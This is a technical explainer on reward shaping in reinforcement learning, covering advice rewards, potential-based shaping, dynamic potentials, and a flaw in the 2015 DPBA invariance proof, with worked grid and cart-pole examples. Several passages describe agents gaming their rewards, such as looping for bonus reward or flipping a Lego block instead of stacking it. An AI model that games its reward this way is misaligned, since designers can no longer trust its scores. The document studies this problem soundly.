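### Why cart-pole does not reveal the problem

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* also notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes. This conflicts with the task in the grid, but in cart-pole the task also rewards longer episodes. A reward cycle there is pushing the cart one way and then the other as the pole leans to each side, which also keeps the pole up.

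The advice still changes the set of optimal policies. The 2015 base reward only penalises dropping the pole, so a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright is optimal under it. But the agent earns advice reward only for pushing towards the lean, and a pole that never leans earns it 0. With $c = 0.1$ and γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the pole up with an approved push at every step collects advice reward worth 10. The two policies are equally good at the task, but only the one that lets the pole wobble can be optimal under $R+R_{adv}$. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the upright pole as an example and say that plain advice loses some optimal policies.

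This already violates policy invariance, which requires the set of optimal policies to stay the same, but the agent can still learn a good policy. As long as some policy collects the advice reward at every step and never drops the pole, the agent can maximise the combined reward and do the task perfectly. The 2015 agent with plain advice came close to the 10,000-step maximum, so nobody could tell from its score that the set of optimal policies had changed.

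The ranking of policies below the top can change much more. Suppose the penalty for dropping the pole is 1. An agent that makes ten approved pushes and drops the pole on the tenth earns about 0.96 in advice reward and loses about 0.91 to the discounted penalty. Its total is slightly above 0, so it ranks above an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright forever. If the agent cannot reach the top policies, for instance because its estimates are too coarse, this distorted ranking may affect which policy it ends up with.

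Balancing the pole can also require pushes that the advice doesn't reward. If the pole leans right but is already swinging quickly back to the left, a push to the left stops it from overshooting. The expert's rule depends only on the lean, so the agent forgoes a reward of 0.1 when it makes this push. This loss is small compared with the loss from dropping the pole, but it gives the agent a reason to let the pole swing more than necessary.

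### How much base reward the advice can cost

In most tasks a designer can't list the possible loops and compare their values, but can still calculate a general limit on the damage using only the size of the advice reward and the discount factor.

Suppose the advice reward is always between 0 and $c$ per step. Let π* be an optimal policy for the base reward and $\hat\pi$ a policy that is optimal for $R+R_{adv}$. By definition, $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much of the sum as π* does:

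$$V^{\hat\pi}_{R}(s)+V^{\hat\pi}_{adv}(s)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}_{R}(s)+V^{\pi^*}_{adv}(s).$$

Moving the base values to one side and the advice values to the other gives

$$V^{\pi^*}_{R}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}_{R}(s)\;\le\;V^{\hat\pi}_{adv}(s)-V^{\pi^*}_{adv}(s)\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the loss in base value. The last step holds because the total discounted reward a policy collects from advice is between 0 and $c/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving $c$ at every step. If the expert can also subtract up to $c$ for bad actions, the limit doubles.

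For the grid with $c = 1$, the bound on the loss is 100. No policy in the grid has a base value above 1, so the bound does not rule out a total loss, which is what happens to the agent that never finishes. With $c = 0.001$, the bound is 0.1. The best possible base value from the starting corner is 0.69, so the agent is certain to get at least 0.59. A designer who can accept a loss of $L$ can set $c$ to $L(1-\gamma)$ without knowing anything about the map or the quality of the advice.

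The bound is loose. At $c = 0.01$ it equals 1 and is useless, although the exact calculation shows that the agent loses nothing. This is largely because the bound ignores the advice reward that the optimal policy collects. That reward is about $31.74\,c$ on a direct route, so the loss from the starting corner is at most $100\,c-31.74\,c=68.26\,c$. At the exact limit of $c = 0.0101$, this is 0.69, which is what the agent loses if it stops going to the goal. The possible loss is therefore smaller when the advice agrees with the optimal policy, but a designer usually doesn't know how often the two agree.

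If the designer wants the best policy to stay the same, the general bound requires very small rewards. A single wasted step lowers an agent's return from the starting corner by about 0.0069. To rule out even one wasted step, $c/(1-\gamma)$ has to be below 0.0069 and $c$ below 0.00007, which is about 150 times stricter than necessary in this grid.

Without discounting, the same argument limits the loss to $c$ times the maximum number of steps. In the 2020 version of cart-pole, the limit is 20 points out of 200, so if perfect balance is possible, any policy optimal for the sum balances for at least 180 of the 200 steps on average. In the 2015 version with γ = 0.99, the bound is 10. If the penalty for a fall is 1, base values lie between −1 and 0, so every policy satisfies this bound.

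*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes a similar comparison for extra rewards from a bounded potential that only increases during training. The advantage these rewards can give a wrong policy eventually becomes arbitrarily small, so a policy that maximises the shaped reward ends up close to optimal for the task. With plain advice, this advantage does not tend to shrink, because the agent can earn as much reward for following advice in the last episode as in the first.

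All these limits apply to a policy that is optimal for the sum. If training stops early and the policy falls short of that optimum, the possible loss in base value grows by the size of the shortfall.

### Three ways to end up with an unwanted policy

When a trained agent does something its designer did not want, the advice may have changed which policy is optimal. There are two other possible causes, and they need different remedies.

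If the shaped reward has a different optimum from the original reward, an agent that fails at the task may still have learned well. The agents in the grid and on the bicycle earned more by going round in loops than by doing the task. A better learning algorithm would find such a policy sooner, so the designer has to change the extra reward or stop adding it.

Even when shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the learner may never reach it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw this in a version of their task with a wall instead of lava, where the agent could see only a 5 by 5 area. Without shaping, all ten runs learned the task. With a potential-based reward that followed the shortest path, three of the ten runs got stuck in loops and had not learned it after 3 million steps.

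In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The shaping reward included a small bonus for every step spent away from the goal. Over a whole discounted episode, the other parts of the shaping reward offset this bonus, but the learning algorithm worked with single steps and short stretches. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the bonus caused the loops, so they shifted the potential to turn it into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the researchers do not settle the cause. With so few runs, the drop from three failures to two is weak evidence that the shift helped.

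*RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety rules, similarly found that potential-based shaping made one learning algorithm slightly unstable and that the algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy. A second algorithm collapsed to the safest available policy, which earned no reward.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) states that a poor potential can only slow learning. This is true for a learner that is certain to converge, such as tabular Sarsa under the usual conditions. But a poor potential can prevent an agent with a limited view and a limited training budget from ever learning the task.

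Finally, the base reward may not match what the designer wanted, even without expert advice. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A policy that flips the block can be optimal for this reward even though it doesn't produce the stack the designer wanted.

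The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as a training reward that fails to preserve the order of preference given by the true objective. This definition also fits plain advice if we take the base reward as the true objective, since $R+R_{adv}$ ranks pushing against a wall above reaching the goal. Anyone who has the base reward can check an advised agent by measuring how well it does on that reward. But the Lego agent's base reward was itself wrong, so a high score would not have shown that the agent had done the task, and someone had to look at the blocks to find out.

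Policy invariance ensures only that the shaping reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. A particular learner may still fail to find an optimal policy, and any mistake in $R$ remains. For example, if a policy-invariant method had sped up the Lego agent's training, the agent would still have learned to flip the block, only sooner.

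## Potential-based shaping: extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping removes the profit from reward cycles by charging for lost progress as well as paying for gains. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher in states that look closer to success. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the shaping reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

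on top of the base reward, with the same discount factor γ that the agent uses. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however badly the designer has chosen the potential. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975, who called it the transformation method.

### The telescoping sum

Suppose the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

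$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in a state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows, and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence this amount because it is already in $s_0$ when it chooses its first action. (Episodes that end need one more condition, which comes below.)

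For any policy π it follows that

$$Q^{\pi}_{R+F}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}_{R}(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that because the identity holds for every policy, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum without shaping falls exactly 0.05 short with it. There is no guarantee that a plain advice reward will preserve optimal or near-optimal policies.

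### A four-step loop

In the 20 by 20 grid, let Φ be the number of moves from the starting corner to a cell. It is 0 at the start and 37 in the cells next to the goal, and we set it to 0 at the goal. An agent in a cell with potential 10 walks in a small square back to the same cell.

| Move | Potential before and after | Plain advice, c = 1 | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 → 11 | 1 | 0.89 |
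| Down | 11 → 12 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Left | 12 → 11 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Up | 11 → 10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Discounted total | | 1.99 | −0.39 |

The total of −0.39 is $(\gamma^4-1)\times 10$, which matches the telescoping sum. An agent that repeats the loop forever collects −10. An agent that goes straight to the goal also collects −10 in shaping rewards, plus a base reward worth $0.99^{27}$, or about 0.76. The two policies' returns therefore differ by exactly the base reward.

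Bahrpeyma notes that a loop can earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is −28 in this cell, and each lap earns about +1.10. Repeated forever, the loop collects 28 in total, the same as the direct route.

Klassen's undiscounted bicycle example works the same way. A bonus of 3 for each forward move had given a round trip a positive total reward. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a forward move earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without shaping.

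### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. For any shaping reward $F$ that isn't potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a base reward $R$ for which no policy that is optimal for $R+F$ is optimal for $R$. A designer who knows nothing about the environment's dynamics can therefore rely only on the potential-based form (apart from harmless changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number).

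The lecture notes *Inverse RL* explain that once the transitions and base reward are fixed, shaping rewards that don't come from a potential may also be safe. Plain advice in the grid is an example. No potential over the cells produces its rewards, yet the shortest routes remain optimal with $c = 0.01$, though not with $c = 1$. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to know the discount factor, the reward at the goal and something about the map, none of which matters for a potential.

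Recent methods use this freedom to add other kinds of extra reward. Generalized Reward Matching, a 2024 method that Bahrpeyma reviews, applies to tasks with episodes. It allows a bonus for almost anything, then subtracts the bonus before the episode ends, increasing the amount to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 is matched five steps later by a penalty of $0.99^{-5}$, or about 1.05, so the two cancel after discounting.

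*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops the requirement that bonuses cancel. The method uses the agent's estimates of base reward to judge whether an action is worse than the current policy. If it is, the method reduces the bonus enough that the action stays worse under the combined reward. Otherwise, it raises the bonus where necessary so that the combined reward doesn't put a good action at a disadvantage. Bahrpeyma reports that this preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. However, the guarantee is more conditional. It assumes that training settles on stable policies, and the correction depends on estimates that may be poor for much of the run.

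### Potentials for actions

Many expert rules are about actions. "Push towards the lean" can't be written as a potential over states, because it recommends a push without rating the state that follows. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action too:

$$F(s,a,s',a')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a).$$

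This method is called look-ahead advice because the shaping reward depends on the agent's next action $a'$. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes, but it now leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's choice of $a_0$. The optimal action values under shaping become $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s,a)$, so the amount subtracted depends on the action.

Take the cell just left of the goal and set Φ = 1 for "right" and "down" and 0 for the other moves. The true value of "right" is 1 and that of "left" is about 0.98. After shaping they are 0 and 0.98, so an agent that simply takes the highest estimate walks away from the goal. To recover the right choice, the agent has to add the potential back whenever it compares actions:

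$$a=\arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)\big].$$

With this correction, the comparison is again 1 against 0.98. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) note that recovering the policy is harder when the best policy is random, as it can be when the agent cannot tell some states apart.

Setting Φ = 1 for recommended actions looks like the natural way to encode advice, but the formula begins with a charge. If the expert gives advice in only one state, following it earns γ × 0 − 1 = −1, and ignoring it earns 0. If the expert gives advice everywhere, the payments for γ = 0.99 are:

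| Current action | Next action recommended | Next action not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | −0.01 | −1 |
| Not recommended | 0.99 | 0 |

In both columns, the recommended action earns 1 less than the alternative. An agent that chose actions only by its learned estimates would learn to avoid the expert's advice.

Adding the potential back reverses this at first. In the single advised state, all estimates start at 0, so the recommended action scores 0 + 1 and the others score 0. The agent follows the advice, receives −1, and with a learning rate of 0.05 lowers its estimate to −0.05, which reduces the score to 0.95. If the action brings no other reward, its score falls below one half after 14 tries. The repeated penalty gradually removes the advice's influence, so the agent's choices come to depend on its experience.

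The same researchers also proposed look-back advice, with $F=\Phi(s_t,a_t)-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. A recommended action immediately earns 1 more than any other, and about 1.01 is subtracted at the following step. After cancellation, the sum depends only on the previous action, so the agent can compare its estimates without a correction. But the reward also depends on the previous action, which is not part of the state, and the usual convergence proofs assume that the reward depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action.

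Neither version lets the expert add a fixed reward for every approved action, as plain advice does. To do that, the potential would have to satisfy $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)=R_{adv}(s,a)$ at every step, so $-\Phi(s,a)$ would have to equal the discounted sum of all advice rewards from that step on. An expert who says "right or down" has not calculated that sum. Dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues, tries to learn such a potential while the agent trains.

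### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents. The first starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives potential-based rewards. The second receives no shaping but starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. Both use Q-learning, a relative of Sarsa whose updates use the highest estimate in the next state. The first agent's temporal-difference error is

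$$R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

Moving the potentials next to the estimates gives

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big],$$

which is the second agent's error. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). An agent that chooses by differences between estimates, as ε-greedy agents do, then behaves identically in both cases. The result extends to Sarsa and Sarsa(λ).

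If an agent stores its estimates in a table, the designer can therefore initialize the table with the potential instead of changing the reward. For look-ahead advice under Sarsa, the same algebra gives starting values of Φ(s,a). In both cases, the expert's advice sets the initial estimates, which the agent gradually revises through experience.

Starting values strongly affect exploration. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent may take exponential time to first reach a goal if its starting values are too low. In a deterministic environment, optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, build an optimistic potential from recordings of another agent. That agent may have had sensors that the learner lacks, which would make ordinary value estimates from its data misleading. They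 therefore compute an upper bound on the optimal value by assuming the best possible outcome for actions that the recorded agent did not choose. On simulated robot-control tasks, this potential sped up learning more than potentials that ignored the hidden information.

Their agents use neural networks, for which the equivalence between shaping rewards and starting values is not exact. Xiao and colleagues explain that a network learns by gradient descent, whose updates depend on the network's initial weights. A shaping reward may therefore have effects, good or bad, that starting values cannot reproduce.

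### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential cannot take in anything the designer or the agent learns later. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change during training if the shaping reward is

$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $s'$. The agent must pay on departure exactly the potential that counted on arrival. Suppose a state has potential 5 when the agent arrives and 8 when it leaves. Subtracting 5 makes the terms cancel. Subtracting 8 costs the agent 3 for no reason connected with the task.

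Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never stopped changing. Agents had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, and received −1 per step and 100 at the goal. One group received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each state it entered. For another, the random potential was between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both groups learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. This contradicted many researchers' assumption that an agent could not settle on a policy until its reward stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that starting values cannot in general reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because the designer sets them before the changes happen.

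Current methods rely on this result. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) derives the potential from the agent's own value estimates, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to keep improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma cautions that when a potential depends on the learner, the theorem applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, so it doesn't guarantee that the original problem keeps its optimal policies.

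The pairing is also easy to get wrong. Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model's score $\Phi(s,g)$ for progress towards the current subgoal $g$, and compute $\gamma\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g)$. If the subgoal changes to $g'$ on arrival, the next step subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$, and the terms don't cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that completes a subgoal with a score of 1 and starts the next with a score of 0.2 keeps 0.99 × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.79, in extra reward. If the planner later returns to the old subgoal, the agent may be able to collect this again. Their proof assumes that the sum telescopes. Their numerical check found the same optimal policy under four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the base reward, but each state had a single fixed potential, so the check couldn't reveal the problem. Using $g'$ in the first term would fix it.

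Learners that reuse stored transitions face a similar risk. Bahrpeyma notes that the shaping terms no longer cancel if the learner recomputes the arrival potential but keeps an old departure potential. Recomputing both with the current potential gives ordinary fixed shaping at that moment, but the learner then works on a series of slightly different problems.

### The end of an episode

When an episode stops after $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices affect both where and when the episode ends, so the first term can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns a base reward of 0 and entering the second earns 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ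 and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state, despite its lower base reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. The shaped rewards are then 0 and 100.

Without this rule, even a potential that contains no advice can change the best policy. In the 2015 version of cart-pole, suppose the penalty for dropping the pole is 1 and every state, including the fallen pole, has potential 10. With γ = 0.99, each step earns 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 from shaping, so balancing forever is worth −10. Dropping the pole on the first step is worth only −1.1, so the agent should drop it at once. If the fallen pole instead has potential 0, dropping it on the first step is worth −11, and balancing is better by 1, the original penalty.

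Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that stop at a time limit. The last state counts as final, so its potential must be 0 in that episode, but it keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it in other episodes. A program that looks up Φ(s) without checking whether the episode has just ended will use the wrong potential for the last state.

### A correct optimum, but no promised speed

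The invariance theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that an agent will learn it quickly. The potential in the four-step loop shows how badly shaping can slow learning. In the cell left of the goal, "right" earns 1 + 0 − 37 = −36, while "left" earns 0.99 × 36 − 37 = −1.36. Their long-run values are −36 and −36.02, so "right" is still better by the original 0.02. But an agent whose estimates start at 0 receives only a large loss the first time it reaches the goal, so it will avoid that move until it has learned that every alternative leads to about the same loss.

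Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the first updates change the value estimates in the right direction. For a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with starting estimates of 0, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the grid's potential by 38 puts it in this range. Each move towards the goal then gives a reward between 0.017 and 0.026, and the final move gives about 0.026 including the base reward.

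A small step forward can earn a negative reward if the potential is already high, because discounting the new state's potential can subtract more than the step adds. In a 60 by 60 grid with one unit of potential per move, this would happen on any approved move after the hundredth. Rescaling the potential does not fix this, because multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the sign of the reward unchanged.

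Müller and Kudenko also tested the ideal potential, the optimal value of each state, which makes the shaped reward 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. In a 25 by 25 grid, agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 still failed to settle within 100,000 steps. Starting at −1 makes the first action an agent tries look better than the rest, even if it is a poor one, while starting at 1 forces the agent to try every action. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and a slightly pessimistic starting value of −0.01 fixed this delay.

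Since starting values are hard to set in a neural network, they suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state. If the base reward is 1 for every step, as in the 2020 cart-pole task, and γ is 0.99, adding 100 to the potential lowers each shaped reward by 1, which cancels the base reward. When the episode ends, the agent loses an extra 100. This helps when the only ending is a fallen pole, but in a task with both good and bad endings, it would discourage the agent from reaching either.

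In some learning algorithms, the shaping rewards largely cancel out and so give little guidance. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, adjusts the probability of each action after an episode ends, according to the total reward that followed the action. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, shaping changes this total by −Φ(s). This change is the same for every action in the state, so it affects the noise in the adjustment but not the average. Xiao and colleagues show that a potential over actions does bias the adjustment, and that removing the bias in the obvious way also removes the advice and leaves the original algorithm. They turn to actor-critic methods, which update the policy during the episode using a second, learned estimate of future reward. In a small grid and a task of driving a car up a hill, their version with advice learned faster and earned more reward.

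An earlier experiment with a simulated humanoid robot suggests that the main practical benefit may be consistency between runs rather than speed. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), trained the robot to run at commanded speeds. They added rewards for an upright body, a target height and symmetrical legs, either directly at each step or as potentials, and trained ten agents with each version and ten with neither. All three groups reached similar performance on the base reward. The potential-based group got there slightly faster and ended slightly higher, and its runs varied about half as much.

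Multiplying the weight of one added reward by factors from 0.1 to 10 produced the larger difference. With direct rewards, a high weight made the agents put the added goal ahead of running, especially when the goal was an upright body, since a runner has to lean and sway. The potential-based agents were far less sensitive to the weight. Even at the normal weights, direct shaping held the body at 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60, while the potential-based agents ran with the body at 0.639 metres.

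These agents did not have the full guarantee. Discounting inside the shaping term had made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues used $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ while the learner kept γ = 0.99. This can be rewritten as

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The agents therefore received proper potential-based shaping plus a direct reward of 1% of the potential at every step. This addition is small enough that it would rarely outweigh the task reward, which fits the reported robustness, but it still breaks exact invariance. Both kinds of shaping also corrected an inward-turned gait that agents learned from the base reward alone. Such a change could happen even with exact invariance, because a neural network trained for a limited time may stop at any of several imperfect policies, and shaping can influence which one.

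## Learning a potential from arbitrary advice, and the error in the proof

An expert who says "right or down" supplies a reward for actions, but potential-based shaping needs a potential. With dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2015, the agent automatically learns a potential from the advice reward while it learns the task. In their experiments, agents learned faster with DPBA than with any other method they tried. They also gave a proof that DPBA leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof contains an error. Once the potential has settled, an agent with DPBA is solving the same problem as an agent with plain advice.

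### The algorithm, step by step

The agent keeps two tables with an entry for every state and action. One holds the usual estimates $Q(s,a)$ and the other holds the potentials $\Phi(s,a)$. Both start at 0. At each time step $t$ the agent does the following:

1. It takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the base reward, arrives in $s'$ and chooses its next action $a'$ from $Q$, ε-greedily.
2. It updates the potential of the pair it has just left, with a learning rate β, and counts the advice reward as a loss:
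$$\Phi_{t+1}(s,a)=\Phi_t(s,a)+\beta\,\delta_\Phi,\qquad \delta_\Phi=-R_{adv}(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi_t(s',a')-\Phi_t(s,a).$$
3. It computes the shaping reward from the new potential of the next pair and the old potential of the pair it has left:
$$F=\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s',a')-\Phi_t(s,a).$$
4. It updates $Q(s,a)$ by Sarsa's usual rule, with $R+F$ in place of $R$.

The update for Φ is Sarsa's rule with $-R_{adv}$ as the reward. Φ therefore comes to equal minus the discounted sum of future advice rewards, which is the potential that the expert could not have worked out by hand.

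The shaping reward starts small and grows. In the 20 by 20 grid, with $c = 1$ and β = 0.1, an agent that goes right from the starting cell for the first time lowers that move's potential from 0 to −0.1. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0, where plain advice would have given 1. If the agent makes a second trip along the same route, the next move also has a potential of −0.1, and the shaping reward is −0.099 + 0.1 = 0.001. Combining the formulas for $F$ and $\delta_\Phi$ gives

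$$F=R_{adv}(s,a)+\delta_\Phi,$$

except when the next pair is the one that the agent has just updated, as happens when it pushes against a wall twice running. At first $\delta_\Phi$ is close to $-R_{adv}$ and cancels the advice. As Φ becomes accurate, $\delta_\Phi$ shrinks and the shaping reward approaches the advice reward.

### What the 2015 paper claimed

Harutyunyan and colleagues made two claims about this algorithm. One is that the shaping reward ends up equal to the expert's advice reward on average. If the agent follows a fixed policy π and Φ has converged to its correct value $\Phi^\pi$, then

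$$F=R_{adv}(s,a)+\gamma\Big(\Phi^\pi(s',a')-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi^\pi(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The term in brackets compares the next pair with the average next pair, so its average is 0. The paper describes it as extra encouragement for transitions that turn out better than expected. Since Φ counts advice as a loss, "better" here means less future advice reward.

In practice the policy changes as the agent learns, and Φ has to change with it. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore require α/β, the ratio of the learning rate of $Q$ to that of Φ, to go to 0. Φ can then converge for the current policy before $Q$ has changed much.

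The other claim is policy invariance. In the paper's derivation, shaping lowers the optimal value of each action by its initial potential, $\Phi_0(s,a)$. If all potentials start at 0, the agent could then take the action with the highest $Q$ without any correction. According to the paper, this guarantee holds even if $\Phi$ doesn't converge, because convergence matters only for expressing the advice faithfully.

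### The 2015 results

In the grid, DPBA learned significantly faster than an agent without advice, while the agent with plain advice got worse. Harutyunyan and colleagues took this as evidence that their method behaved as a true potential-based method. They left out a fixed potential equal to the sum of the cell's coordinates because it encodes knowledge about positions instead of actions. They note that this potential does better at the start because the agent doesn't have to learn it.

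They compared DPBA with two other potential-based learners on cart-pole. One used the advice reward itself as the potential, which is close to the look-ahead advice of Wiewiora and his co-authors. The other used a fixed potential that decreased with the square of the pole's angle. The figures show how many steps the pole stayed balanced, out of a maximum of 10,000, over 50 runs of 100 episodes, with standard errors.

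| Discount factor | Part of training | Advice used as the potential | Fixed angle potential | DPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each | Last 10 episodes | 8,618.4 ± 107.3 | 9,860.0 ± 56.1 | 9,982.4 ± 18.4 |
| Best for each | All 100 episodes | 3,962.5 ± 287.2 | 8,292.3 ± 261.6 | 9,180.5 ± 209.8 |
| 0.8 for all | Last 10 episodes | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 3,744.6 ± 136.2 | 8,662.2 ± 60.9 |
| 0.8 for all | All 100 episodes | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 2,117.5 ± 102.0 | 5,228.0 ± 274.0 |

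DPBA came first in every row, and it also beat plain advice, which reached 9,511.0 steps at the end of training with its best discount factor. DPBA led the fixed angle potential by only 122 steps at the end, because both learners were close to the maximum, but by 888 steps over the whole run. The angle potential also uses different knowledge, so this comparison reflects differences between the two hints as well as between the two methods.

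With a discount factor of 0.8, the learner that used advice directly as a potential kept the pole up for only 80 steps, compared with more than 5,000 without advice. Look-ahead advice works only if the agent adds the potential back when it compares actions, and the paper doesn't say whether this learner did so.

The best discount factor was 0.4 for DPBA and 0.99 for the two other potential-based learners. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that a smaller γ makes Φ settle sooner, and that an agent with informative rewards at every step has less need to look ahead. But γ = 0.4 also makes the agent nearly ignore the task's own reward, which in this version of cart-pole is a penalty when the pole falls. If the penalty is 1, a fall three steps away counts for $0.4^3$, or 0.064, which is less than the 0.1 that the expert gives for a single approved push. The agent with the best result was therefore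 mostly learning to obey the expert's rule. Its score shows that the rule is good enough to keep a pole up, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform with a rule that conflicts with the task.

The group also tried DPBA with live human advice in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015). People watched an agent play a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. and pressed a key whenever it did something good. They gave advice during the first 5 episodes, while the agent made 25 decisions per second, and the agent then learned alone for another 95 episodes. Advisers approved only about 45 actions per run. The table gives the points the agent collected, averaged over 21 runs.

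| Part of training | No adviser | Non-expert adviser | Expert adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 episodes | −376 ± 51 | 401 ± 54 | 402 ± 62 |
| Whole run | 470 ± 83 | 677 ± 60 | 774 ± 47 |

This is a large early gain from very little advice, and expert and non-expert advisers did not differ significantly. The paper repeats the guarantee that poor advice cannot do lasting harm. The guarantee probably held in this experiment because the advice stopped, which has nothing to do with the proof. If the agent keeps updating Φ without new advice, the potentials drift back to 0 and the shaping reward disappears.

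### Which potential the agent has to add back

With action potentials, the agent must add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it chooses an action, and the error concerns this correction. In DPBA the potential changes at every step, so the correction depends on which version the agent adds.

The 2015 proof adds up all the shaping rewards from the first step of training. They telescope to $-\Phi_0(s,a)$, which is 0. This sum is correct, but it applies only to the state and action with which the agent begins its training. The agent makes nearly all its decisions later. Behboudian and colleagues, whose authors include Anna Harutyunyan, the first author of the 2015 paper, redid the derivation for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ at an arbitrary time $t$. Such an agent can collect only the shaping rewards that are still to come:

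$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k F_{t+k+1}\right]=-\Phi_t(s,a).$$

For every policy π it follows that

$$Q^{\pi}_{R+F}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}_{R}(s,a)-\Phi_t(s,a),$$

and the agent has to choose

$$a=\arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi_t(s,a)\big].$$

The derivation assumes that potentials are bounded and, if episodes end, that the final state has a potential of 0. The correction is the current potential, which is 0 everywhere at the start of training. With advice rewards of 1, it soon becomes nonzero and differs between actions.

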